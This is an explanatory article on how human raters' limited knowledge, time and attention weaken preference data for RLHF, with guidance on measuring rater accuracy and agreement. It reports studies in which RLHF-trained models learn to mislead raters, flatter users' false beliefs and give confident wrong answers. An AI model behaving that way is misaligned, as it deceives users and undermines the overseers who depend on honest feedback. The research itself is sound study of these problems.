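# How the limits of human raters constrain preference data for training AI systems

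## What preference data is and what it asks of the people who give it

Preference data consists of judgements about which of two outputs from an AI system is better. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it in the later stages of training, after a model has learned to continue text. The people who make the judgements are called raters, annotators or labellers. Some are paid contractors, and others are ordinary users who click on the answer they like. Each judgement is a preference label, which records which output the rater preferred for a given prompt.

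The best-known method for using such labels, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), depends on raters being able to tell which output is better. Current models answer questions about tax law and write long programs, and a rater who cannot check such work may still have to pick an output. The label then reflects which output looked better, and the training data does not distinguish it from a label given by someone who could check the work.

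### From one label to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a language model whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, and the model produces two answers. Output A is a friendly, confident assurance that an over-the-counter painkiller is fine. Output B is longer and less soothing, with a warning that the combination can harm the kidneys and weaken the effect of the blood-pressure drug. B is the better answer, but a rater who reads both clicks on A.

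*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used such clicks to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank four to nine outputs for each prompt, which gave between six and 36 pairs per ranking. Because of cost, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each. The team used the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number that scores the output.

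The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into ratings. If r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

which is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 73%; a difference of 2 gives 88%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points gives the chance that one player beats the other. Only the gap matters. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction.

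Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices raters made become more probable. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 for a click on A and would have been 1.31 for a click on B, so a surprising label moves the scores further than an expected one. Over many labels, the gap between the scores settles where the predicted probabilities match how often raters make each choice. If 73 of every 100 raters pick answers like A over answers like B, the gap ends up close to 1. The formula has no term for whether either answer is true or how good it is in absolute terms, and a rater who sees two wrong answers can still pick the less bad one.

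The last step trains the policy, the model that writes the answers. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and no human labels for this step. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The team subtracted from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting model, because the reward model's scores are less reliable for outputs unlike those the raters saw. In the painkiller case, the policy learns to give more confident assurances.

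Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the pairs to make the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO uses the same logistic function, and a mistaken label also pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

### Why developers ask for comparisons

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour but cannot demonstrate it. For example, it is hard to make a simulated robot do a backflip by controlling its joints, but almost anyone can see which of two attempts is closer to one. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and took three to five seconds per pair on average. About an hour of human time was enough to teach the backflip. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people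 found comparing easier in some domains and the results were equally useful. If a contractor said two clips could not be compared, the researchers left that pair out of the data.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to text. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred summaries from the smaller model they trained on these comparisons to ones written by people 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to prompts from OpenAI's customers. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

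These results explain why the method spread, but they also show that the judging got harder. A rater can judge a backflip at a glance but has to read the post to judge a summary. Judging responses to customers' prompts can require almost any kind of expertise, and Ouyang and colleagues generally told raters to skip items for which they lacked it. Some raters used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they did not speak.

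The usual argument for comparisons is that judging is easier than doing. In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives this as a central reason why preference data works so well, since both people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. This is plausible for poems and backflips, but training needs correct judgments, and raters can be wrong even when judging is easier than doing. In the painkiller case the advantage nearly disappears, because a rater needs the same fact to choose B that a writer needs to produce it.

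### What human labels are still for in 2026

Human labels are no longer the only source of preference data. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check an answer automatically, and for many other tasks they have another language model choose between the outputs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, describes training as having moved well beyond human feedback alone, though human feedback remains central. Lambert reports that the balance of human and AI labels behind the leading companies' latest models is not publicly known.

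The clearest remaining use of preference data is for questions without a checkable answer, such as which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. Developers buy labels for these from specialist firms. Lambert's example of a smaller contract runs for six weeks and costs about $500,000. Developers also ask users to choose between two answers or to rate an answer with a thumbs up or down, and may use the responses for training or only to compare models. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026.

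Cost, however, favours AI-labelled data. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put the cost of a human-labelled example at about $1.30 and that of an AI-generated and AI-labelled one at one to two cents. They trained three small open models on each kind, and the AI-labelled data did as well or better at every matched budget up to $1,000. Human data did better only at $13,000, and then only for helpfulness in two of the three models. A language model also did the final scoring, so preferences shared by AI judges could have raised the scores for the AI-labelled data. Two of the researchers checked the scoring model by labelling 50 comparisons per task by hand, and it agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other.

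That check is typical, so human judgement matters even where machines do the labelling. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines the bias of an AI judge as any departure from human preferences, so a judge that prefers output B when most people would pick A counts as biased. Developers can also reuse old human judgements. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe, used a reward model that others had published for its reinforcement learning and collected no new human labels. Any mistakes in the labels used to train that reward model can reach a system whose developers never hired a rater.

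### The three rewards

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are often all called "reward".

The oracle reward is what the developer truly wants, such as a correct answer or a working program. Establishing it usually takes experts, often several, working without a time limit, which is too expensive for training at scale. The human reward is what raters approve in practice, typically judging alone and with limited time. The proxy human reward is a cheap automatic substitute for the human reward, usually a reward model's score, and is what training optimises.

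For the painkiller question, the oracle reward is higher for B and the human reward is higher for A. The proxy reward is also higher for A, because the reward model that produces it correctly predicts the raters' preference. More labels and a larger reward model can bring the proxy closer to the human reward, but they don't bring the human reward closer to the oracle reward. This second gap mattered when Wen and colleagues trained models with RLHF and found that approval rose while correctness barely changed.

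For raters' approval to coincide with what the developer wants, a rater needs four things.

The first requirement is knowledge of the subject. A rater who has never heard of an interaction between two drugs can judge an answer about it only by its tone and fluency.

Raters also need time. They can judge a two-second clip in a few seconds, but Wen and colleagues gave their raters three minutes to check an answer about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Comparable studies allow roughly the same time, which is too short to read such a passage carefully. People under this time pressure fall back on shortcuts, and Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive or long.

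Raters also need access to the evidence. To judge a summary, they need the original post, and to judge a claim about the world, they need some way to look it up. Sometimes the evidence isn't available. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked raters whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would later use the text. Their raters also had to guess what users meant, because they hadn't written the prompts themselves.

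Finally, raters need a clear criterion. In an OpenAI project that preceded the work of Stiennon and colleagues, the labellers had a different notion of quality from the researchers. They rated the resulting summaries highly, while the researchers thought them fairly poor. Instructions can also change midway. Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness first when labelling training data, then truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished model. On a prompt where those aims conflict, a rater who followed the instructions would give opposite labels in the two phases.

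### Gold labels, two kinds of error and the rater ceiling

Researchers decide whether a rater is wrong by comparing the rater's answer with a gold label, the answer they treat as correct. For the long passages in Wen and colleagues' study, the gold label was the answer chosen by three to five people who had no time limit. Gold labels can be mistaken, but researchers make them under better conditions than the raters' labels.

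An independent error is a mistake unrelated to the mistakes of other raters, such as a slip of the mouse. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such errors in their reward model by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers would be right by chance, so a pair with one obviously better clip would still get the right label 95% of the time, and a few extra labels would be enough to correct an error.

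A shared error is a mistake that many raters make in the same direction on the same kind of output. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward humility about uncertain facts, and suspected that the raters had come to favour hedging in general. The trained model, asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. If the raters did favour hedging, more labels from them would only have reinforced the reward model's high scores for it.

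Errors that raters share set the rater ceiling, which is the highest accuracy a group of raters can reach with given time and tools, however many labels they give. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that their student programmers ran an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and did not try large numbers or other complicated inputs. A program that fails only on very large numbers would pass nearly all such checks, whether ten students checked it or a thousand. The same students would have a higher ceiling if they had a better set of tests.

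### Being unable to judge and holding different values

Raters can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. Two pharmacists who both know about the drug interaction may differ on whether the warning should be blunt or gentle, and no gold label can settle that. A rough way to distinguish errors from differences in values is to give raters the information or time they lacked. If the person who chose A learns about the kidneys and switches to B, the first label was an error by that person's own standards. If two people know the same facts, have had all the time they want and still choose differently, they probably value different things. The test is imperfect because, as Lambert points out, preferences drift during labelling and depend on how a question is framed, so a changed mind does not always mean a corrected mistake.

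A separate literature covers disagreement over values, and much of it starts from the question of whose feedback a model should learn from, which *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) raises. Ouyang and colleagues openly reported that their feedback came from mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers wrote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls this arrangement extension, because the raters extend the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers could label themselves. Under extension, a rater who disagrees with the designers counts as having made an error, even if the two simply want different things. Stiennon and colleagues thought this was acceptable for summaries, but they doubted that researchers' labels should be the gold standard where people disagree about how a model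 should behave.

From here on, the limits of raters means limits of ability. A single click often reflects both a rater's ability to judge a response and their values, and some projects now ask about these separately. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle personal information, had between two and six people look at each pair of responses in the training data. They marked which response they preferred and whether each one leaked sensitive information or left out something the task required, and they gave a written explanation. From those answers, a developer can see whether two raters who disagree read the response differently, or agreed on its contents but weighed privacy against usefulness differently.

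## Where raters misjudge model outputs, and why

Experiments point to three reasons raters misjudge outputs. Raters may lack the knowledge to check an output, or they may have too little time or attention to use the knowledge they have. They still have to give a label, so many rely on surface features such as length, fluency, a confident tone or agreement with the user. Relying on surface features harms preference data the most, because raters who all trust a confident tone make the same error.

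### Missing knowledge

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested how people choose between two convincing answers when only one is true. They used 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum. In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. One answer corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed. To make the false answers persuasive, the team generated 4,096 per misconception and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Five crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) then judged each pair without internet access.

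The workers usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The easiest misconceptions included the claim that climate change is a hoax, and the hardest included the claim that the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational. A rater who remembers that the square root of two times itself is two can quickly reject that second claim, but a rater who doesn't has to choose between two fluent explanations. The reward model used to train Claude 2 was itself trained partly on human labels, and it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

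The decline may be somewhat overstated. The team ranked difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true, and they warn that a few may be true. Those would tend to fall in the hardest groups, where a worker who correctly agreed with the user would be counted as mistaken.

An answer can be easy to judge even when the question is hard. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) asked mostly non-expert participants to mark language models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant (not really answering the question), or to say they were unsure. The questions covered additions of up to 100 digits, anagrams of up to 20 letters, the sizes and locations of cities, science from school to graduate level, and practical jobs such as rescheduling a conference agenda. The researchers looked in each subject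 for a range of difficulty where people seldom accepted a wrong answer, and found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams.

Anagrams show that a question can be hard to answer but easy to check. On the researchers' scale, which estimates how many people would fail a question, "elmtweoascnednkg" scores 97 out of 100, yet anyone who sees the answer "acknowledgements" can check it letter by letter. Naming the largest city within 27 kilometres of Toronto scores 92, and a rater without a map has no comparable way to check the answer. The same is true of the painkiller question. How a rater would check an answer is therefore a better guide for planners than how hard the question looks.

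Zhou and colleagues found that models made more mistakes on harder questions. Participants could recognise which questions were difficult, but they did not reject more answers as difficulty rose. Anyone planning data collection therefore can't rely on raters to flag the items they are unable to judge.

### Too little time or attention

People who know the field also miss errors when checking takes work. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024) examined answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The answers came from the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Labelling them took about 216 person-hours and showed that 52% contained at least one error.

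The team then ran a much smaller study of whether programmers notice such errors. The participants were eleven students and one software engineer. For each question, they rated one answer from ChatGPT and one from a person, without being told which was which. They could search the web, read documentation and run code, but they could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each participant had 20 minutes, and together they rated 56 pairs, averaging a little over four minutes per pair.

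Participants failed to identify 39% of the incorrect answers, a false positive rate that measures how often raters accept wrong outputs as correct. They did better on average than that figure suggests, giving human answers a mean correctness rating of 4.4 out of 5 and ChatGPT's 3.2. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of cases, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Random picks among ChatGPT's answers would have been wrong about 63% of the time, because it answered five of the study's eight questions incorrectly. With so few pairs, the gap between 77% and 63% could be due to chance, but participants showed no sign of preferring ChatGPT mainly when it was right.

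The kind of error helps explain why participants missed so many. Only 2% of the code errors in the 517 answers were syntax errors, which usually stop a program at once. Faulty logic accounted for 48%, and wrong use of a function or library for 39%. A rater may have to run the code on the right input or read the documentation to find these. Kabir and colleagues observed that participants often missed errors that required such checks.

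When the researchers asked why they had accepted wrong answers, six of the twelve participants blamed a lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between missing an error and familiarity with the topic, but with so few participants they could easily have missed a real one. They also gave everyone the same amount of time, so the study can't show how many of the missed errors participants would have caught with another ten minutes.

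Some raters pay very little attention, which is a separate problem from lack of time. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to judge short texts and explain their judgements. The researchers rejected the work of 445 people, 18.6% of the total, for reasons such as copying text from the task or giving explanations too vague to interpret.

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found a problem that remains after careless raters are removed. Crowd workers checked model-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for a list of errors. As an attention check, the study included outputs written for a different prompt. Workers rated the misplaced output lower than the one it was paired with more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading.

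But the workers also marked the outputs paired with the wrong request as less factual, although their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Attaching a product description to the wrong product does not make the description false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers formed a first impression of each output and let it influence their answers to the detailed questions. Attention checks can show that raters read an output, but not whether they verified anything in it.

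Judging roughly from their pay, workers typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair of outputs, including any searches on Google or Wikipedia, which the instructions asked for. They earned £0.60 per pair, and median earnings across the experiments were above £13 an hour.

In the same project, a separate group scored 900 outputs from 1 to 5 on whatever they thought important. Hosking and colleagues compared these scores with the errors that the first group had marked. Refusals to answer lowered scores the most. Factual errors and misreporting of the source text lowered them much less, although both can make a summary useless. Raters can see a refusal in the first line, but they notice a misreported figure only if they go back to the article. The first group also gave overall scores, after checking for errors, and their scores followed the errors more closely. Raters could therefore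 have noticed some of the errors that overall scores don't reflect if the task had directed them to look.

### What raters look at instead

#### Fluency

Clark and colleagues gave 780 untrained readers five stories, news articles or recipes each, some written by people and others by a language model. Readers who compared human writing with that of GPT-2, a model from 2019, identified the source correctly 57.9% of the time. With GPT-3, released a year later, accuracy fell to 49.9%, no better than guessing. Readers were no less confident with GPT-3 and still answered "definitely" about half the time.

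Telling human from machine text is a different task from judging quality. A reader who can't tell whether GPT-3 wrote a recipe may still be able to judge whether the recipe is good. The reasons readers gave for their guesses are more relevant to preference data. The researchers classified the reasons in 150 of the readers' comments on GPT-3 and human texts, and found that 47% concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, while 25% concerned content. Readers also cited the same features, such as formality or spelling mistakes, as evidence both for and against human authorship. Form is a poor guide when a model seldom makes grammatical mistakes, and raters who rely on it will have little reason to check fluent output for false claims.

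Brief training raised the readers' confidence more than their accuracy. The researchers tried written instructions, practice on three texts with the answers explained, and practice on three pairs of texts. Practice on single texts worked best, but it raised accuracy only to 55%, and the improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. The share of the readers' reasons that concerned content doubled to 50%, and the share of "definitely" answers rose to about 65%.

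#### Confident tone

The clearest evidence on tone comes from a second experiment by Hosking and colleagues. They gave models hidden instructions to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers then marked errors without seeing the instructions. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate the true number of errors. The figures below exclude outputs in which the model refused to answer.

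| Wording of the output | Share that crowd workers marked as containing factual errors | Share that the researchers marked |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the wording became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowd workers marked fewer. The workers marked errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious outputs, but at only about a tenth of it in assertive ones. The researchers found fewer errors in cautious outputs partly because these tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. That cannot explain why the workers marked fewer errors in assertive outputs.

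The percentages in the researchers' column come from a small sample of 300 outputs divided among five styles of wording, so each probably rests on about 60 outputs and a dozen or so errors. The researchers also acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased. The exact rates are uncertain, but the gap for assertive outputs is large enough that judging a few disputed cases differently would not eliminate it.

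Unlike tone, complicated language did not make workers noticeably more trusting. The researchers found factual errors in 25.0% of outputs in simple language and 18.6% of those in complex language, while workers reported errors in only 5.1% and 4.4%, so they missed most errors in both. Tone is therefore the better warning sign for someone screening outputs.

Assertiveness also correlated with perceived quality, at 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This alone doesn't prove that raters reward confidence, because good answers may sound more confident. If raters do reward it, training on their labels should make models more assertive, and Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that this happens. Meta's Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score. But Cohere also used preference scores to train Command,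 though by a different method, and the two models differ in size and much else. A proper test would start from one model and vary only the feedback.

#### Length

Hosking and colleagues found that workers scored longer outputs higher until the outputs became repetitive. In the programming study, Kabir and colleagues judged 77% of ChatGPT's answers to be too wordy. Yet seven of the twelve participants said that thorough, easy-to-read solutions and insightful explanations had led them to believe wrong answers. Preferring a longer answer can be reasonable, since it may cover a case that a shorter one omits. Neither team compared long and short versions of the same content, so it's unclear how much of the preference is for length itself. The most worrying pairs for a planner are those in which the longer output adds explanation around the same unchecked claim.

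#### Agreement with the user

A rater may also prefer an answer because it agrees with the user. Researchers call the resulting model behaviour sycophancy, which means seeking approval in ways the developer doesn't want. The misconception experiment mainly tested whether crowd workers could resist a persuasive argument, since they were not the users who had stated the false belief. Sharma and colleagues used existing labels to study agreement itself.

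"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzed 15,000 pairs of outputs from Anthropic's public dataset of human preference labels for helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the two outputs in each pair on 23 features, including which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's stated beliefs. A statistical model fitted to these features predicted the human label correctly on 71.3% of pairs it had not seen. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset did about as well, so the features captured much of what could be predicted about the raters' choices.

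Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors of a preference, though an authoritative tone predicted it better under some conditions. Truthfulness also made an output more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6%, which hardly matters on any one pair. But the bias toward agreeing with the user works in the same direction over thousands of pairs, so it becomes a shared error wherever the user is wrong.

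Often, however, the user is right and agreement is the correct answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore grades agreement by whether the user's claim was valid. Across three datasets, including the one from Anthropic, preferred outputs were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. This narrows the earlier finding considerably. The pressure to agree depends on the topic, the user and how the labels are collected, so a planner should look for it in prompts that contain a doubtful claim and need not suspect every friendly answer.

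### Whether better models make errors rarer or harder to see

The experiments described here used models that developers have long since replaced, from GPT-2 to 2023 models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. The percentages are a poor guide to how often a model makes mistakes in 2026, and 52% is almost certainly far too high for a current model on ordinary programming questions. The findings about how errors changed as models improved may stay relevant for longer.

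Zhou and colleagues followed that change across 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the openly developed BLOOM. Larger models gave more correct answers, as did models trained further on instructions or human feedback. Early models often produced text that didn't answer the question, which a rater can dismiss at a glance. Later models gave plausible wrong answers in place of many of these non-answers, which almost disappeared in GPT-4. Failures overall became rarer, but larger models did not give fewer wrong answers. The newer models were still unreliable on easy questions, since GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty.

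Zhou and colleagues note that developers had usually penalised answers that hedged or looked uncertain. This is consistent with raters preferring assertive outputs, although the study did not test whether raters' preferences caused the change. It also excluded models that use tools or advanced reasoning techniques, as many current models do. These models may make fewer plausible-looking mistakes, or they may make them in longer and more persuasive answers, and results from 2023 cannot show which.

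For the models studied, failures became rarer and the remaining ones became harder to spot. If the same holds for current models, preference data could get better overall and still become less useful for correcting mistakes. At the rates in the programming study, about 52 of every 100 answers would be wrong, and raters would accept about 20 of those. A hypothetical better model might get only ten wrong, but so convincingly that raters accept eight. Raters would then accept fewer wrong answers in total, but they would misjudge 80% of the wrong answers instead of 39%, and those are the cases where the developer most needs a correct label. A planner should therefore ask how often raters catch wrong outputs, not only how often they are right overall.

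### Warning signs

Before ordering labels, a planner can read a sample of prompts and outputs and look for these signs:

- **The rater has no quick way to check the answer.** In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people were safe judges only of easy additions and many anagrams.
- **Both outputs argue well, and choosing between them takes a fact that most raters don't know.** The crowd workers of Sharma and colleagues became less reliable on harder misconceptions.
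- **A mistake would show only when someone runs the code or reads the documentation.** Programmers in the study by Kabir and colleagues often missed such errors, even with the tools to find them.
- **Raters explain their choices by grammar and style.** Clark and colleagues found this among readers who could not tell GPT-3's writing from a person's.
- **One output sounds much surer than the other, or is much longer.** Hosking and colleagues found that workers marked the fewest factual errors in assertive outputs and gave longer outputs higher scores.
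- **The user's prompt contains a false or doubtful claim.** Raters' general lean towards agreement, which Sharma and colleagues measured, does harm here, while *From Preference Data to Personalization* shows that elsewhere agreement is often appropriate.

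## Measuring how accurate a group of raters is

A planner can use warning signs to identify items that raters may get wrong, but measuring how often they do requires comparing their labels with more accurate ones. For many published datasets, the only reported figure is how often raters agree with each other. Agreement is easier to measure than accuracy, but it can be high when accuracy is low.

### The procedure

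Measuring raters' accuracy starts with a gold set, a collection of items with trusted gold labels. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues built one at Google DeepMind from 1,918 sentences in answers by Google's Gemini. Three raters trained in fact-checking marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority answer became the gold label. The team dropped any sentence that any of the three thought needed no checking. This made the gold labels cleaner but also removed some unclear items of the kind ordinary raters still have to judge.

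For preference data, the gold items are pairs of outputs that experts label without a time limit. They should include the kinds of pairs that the planner expects to mislead raters. Easy attention checks make poor gold items because raters can pass them and still miss most factual errors, as the crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study did.

If 5% of the gold labels are wrong, a rater who is right 90% of the time will score about 86%, provided the rater's mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the labels. If the experts are misled by the same confident tone as the raters, the raters' score will be too high instead.

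The precision of an accuracy estimate also depends on the number of gold items. A rater who is right 80% of the time could easily score from 72% to 88% on 100 gold items. With 400 items, the range narrows to about 76% to 84%. A few hundred gold labels are therefore enough to measure a group's accuracy, but seldom enough to rank its members by accuracy.

The next step is to hide the gold items among ordinary ones, in the same format and at the same pace. Raters who recognise a test may take more care over it than over their other work, especially if their pay depends on how they do on the test.

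The planner should also give raters some items twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, preferably in a different session and with at least 20 other items in between. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to notice someone who answers at random but too few to measure a rater's consistency precisely. A rater who normally repeats their answer 80% of the time could by chance do so on anywhere from 12 to 19 of 20 repeats. Repeating 5% of the items in a job of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

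Some pairs should appear in both orders, because position can affect the choice. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5% (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). The researchers could not tell whether raters favoured what they had read last or whether stronger models happened to have written more of the second responses. Showing the same pairs in reverse order would have distinguished the two explanations.

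Once labelling is under way, experts without a time limit should relabel a random sample of ordinary items, without seeing the original labels. The planner chose the gold items in advance, so they may miss a kind of error that nobody anticipated. Relabelling is the step that takes the most time. Kabir and colleagues spent about 25 minutes per answer when they carefully labelled ChatGPT's programming answers.

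Finally, the planner should report accuracy by difficulty as well as overall. Jain and colleagues gave their sentences to crowd workers screened for general competence but not for fact-checking. The workers' majority vote was right on 80.6% of all the sentences, but on only 71.3% of the 280 that an AI fact-checker was least sure about, compared with about 82% of the rest. Sorting by an AI's uncertainty takes little work, but it will miss items that both the AI and the raters find easy and get wrong.

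### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

A planner without gold labels can still measure inter-rater agreement. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that raters fairly often agree by chance. For example, two people who choose between outputs A and B by tossing coins will agree half the time on average.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

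κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the product of the two raters' rates of using a label, summed over all the labels. If both raters pick A half the time and B the other half, it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%. Observed agreement of 73% then gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

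Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly every item gets the same label. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for when an AI assistant should apply what it remembers about a user's preferences, had two people check its materials. On one question they agreed 97.75% of the time. But both said yes so often that chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement, so kappa was −0.010. On a question about whether remembered preferences applied, agreement of 99.25% gave a kappa of 0.985. The first question had too few exceptions to show whether the checkers could recognise one, so its low kappa does not mean they were careless.

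Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha calculates the expected disagreement by pooling everyone's labels and pairing them at random. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, so it suits projects where each person labels only some of the items. For two raters choosing between A and B, it is almost the same as kappa. If they agree on 73% of items and the two labels are used equally often, both measures come to about 0.46.

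When raters also say how much better an output is, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. NVIDIA's raters used a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The penalty grows with the square of the distance between two ratings, so a disagreement between −3 and 3 is penalised far more than one between −1 and 1. This is sensible for measuring strength of preference, but −1 and 1 are opposite labels for training, and weighted kappa can be high despite many such reversals.

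### Agreement in published datasets

Ouyang and colleagues reported percentage agreement for InstructGPT. *TaP* (2025), which generates preference data automatically, also reported percentage agreement and compared human and AI labels on 300 of its pairs. NVIDIA reported weighted kappa for its datasets *HelpSteer2* (2024), in which raters scored single responses, the companion HelpSteer2-Preference, and the larger *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), collected from over 6,400 raters.

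| Dataset | Measure | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, raters who made the training data | Percentage agreement | 72.6% | Not reported |
| InstructGPT, separate raters | Percentage agreement | 77.3% | Not reported |
| TaP, human raters | Percentage agreement | Nearly 80% | Not reported |
| TaP, AI raters | Percentage agreement | Over 90% | Not reported |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness scores | Weighted kappa | 0.465 | 0.706 |
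| HelpSteer2-Preference | Weighted kappa | 0.489 | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Weighted kappa | Not reported | 0.890 |

The percentages and kappas are on different scales, so 77.3% can't be compared with 0.706. The NVIDIA figures also depend heavily on how the labels were reviewed and filtered before agreement was calculated. For HelpSteer2, the labelling company had at least two people review each annotation. HelpSteer2-Preference collected three to five labels per task, kept the three most similar and dropped the 10% of tasks where even those three were far apart. That raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. Dropping tasks with no clear overall preference, 22% of the samples, raised it to 0.878.

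Some of that rise is automatic. If five people chose between A and B by tossing coins, at least three would choose the same letter, so keeping the three most similar labels would always produce perfect agreement. NVIDIA's scale has six points, so the effect is weaker, but it still raises agreement.

Removing outliers may well discard careless labels, but it will also discard the label of the one rater who looked up the drug interaction while the others chose the friendlier answer. The 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference was measured after similar filtering, and the researchers attribute it partly to that filtering and partly to stricter recruitment and quality control. The 0.489 figure is more informative for judging the raters themselves.

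### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose two raters are each right 84% of the time and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, since there are only two options:

0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73

Their agreement is 73%, about what Ouyang and colleagues found among the raters who made their training data.

Now take raters who all fall for the same wrong output on 30% of items, perhaps because it sounds more confident, and who are each right 95% of the time on the rest. They always agree on the misleading items, and they agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the others:

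0.30 + 0.70 × 0.905 = 0.93

These raters agree on 93% of items but are right on only 66.5% (0.70 × 0.95). If each output wins about half the time, their kappa is 0.87, compared with 0.46 for the raters who are right 84% of the time, so choosing the group with the higher kappa would produce less accurate labels.

Agreement sets an upper limit on accuracy. When two raters disagree about a pair that has a right answer, one of them must be wrong. Agreement of 72.6% means disagreement on 27.4% of items, so the raters' average error rate is at least half of that and their average accuracy is at most 86.3%. They would reach that maximum only if they were right every time they agreed. If they were wrong every time they agreed, their average accuracy would be 13.7%, with the same agreement.

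The same caution applies to AI raters. *TaP* reasonably treats their agreement with people, which reached 90% in the best case, as a sign that their labels reflect human preferences. Agreement among the AI raters was also over 90%, but this is weaker evidence because models may have learned the same mistakes from similar data.

### What voting adds

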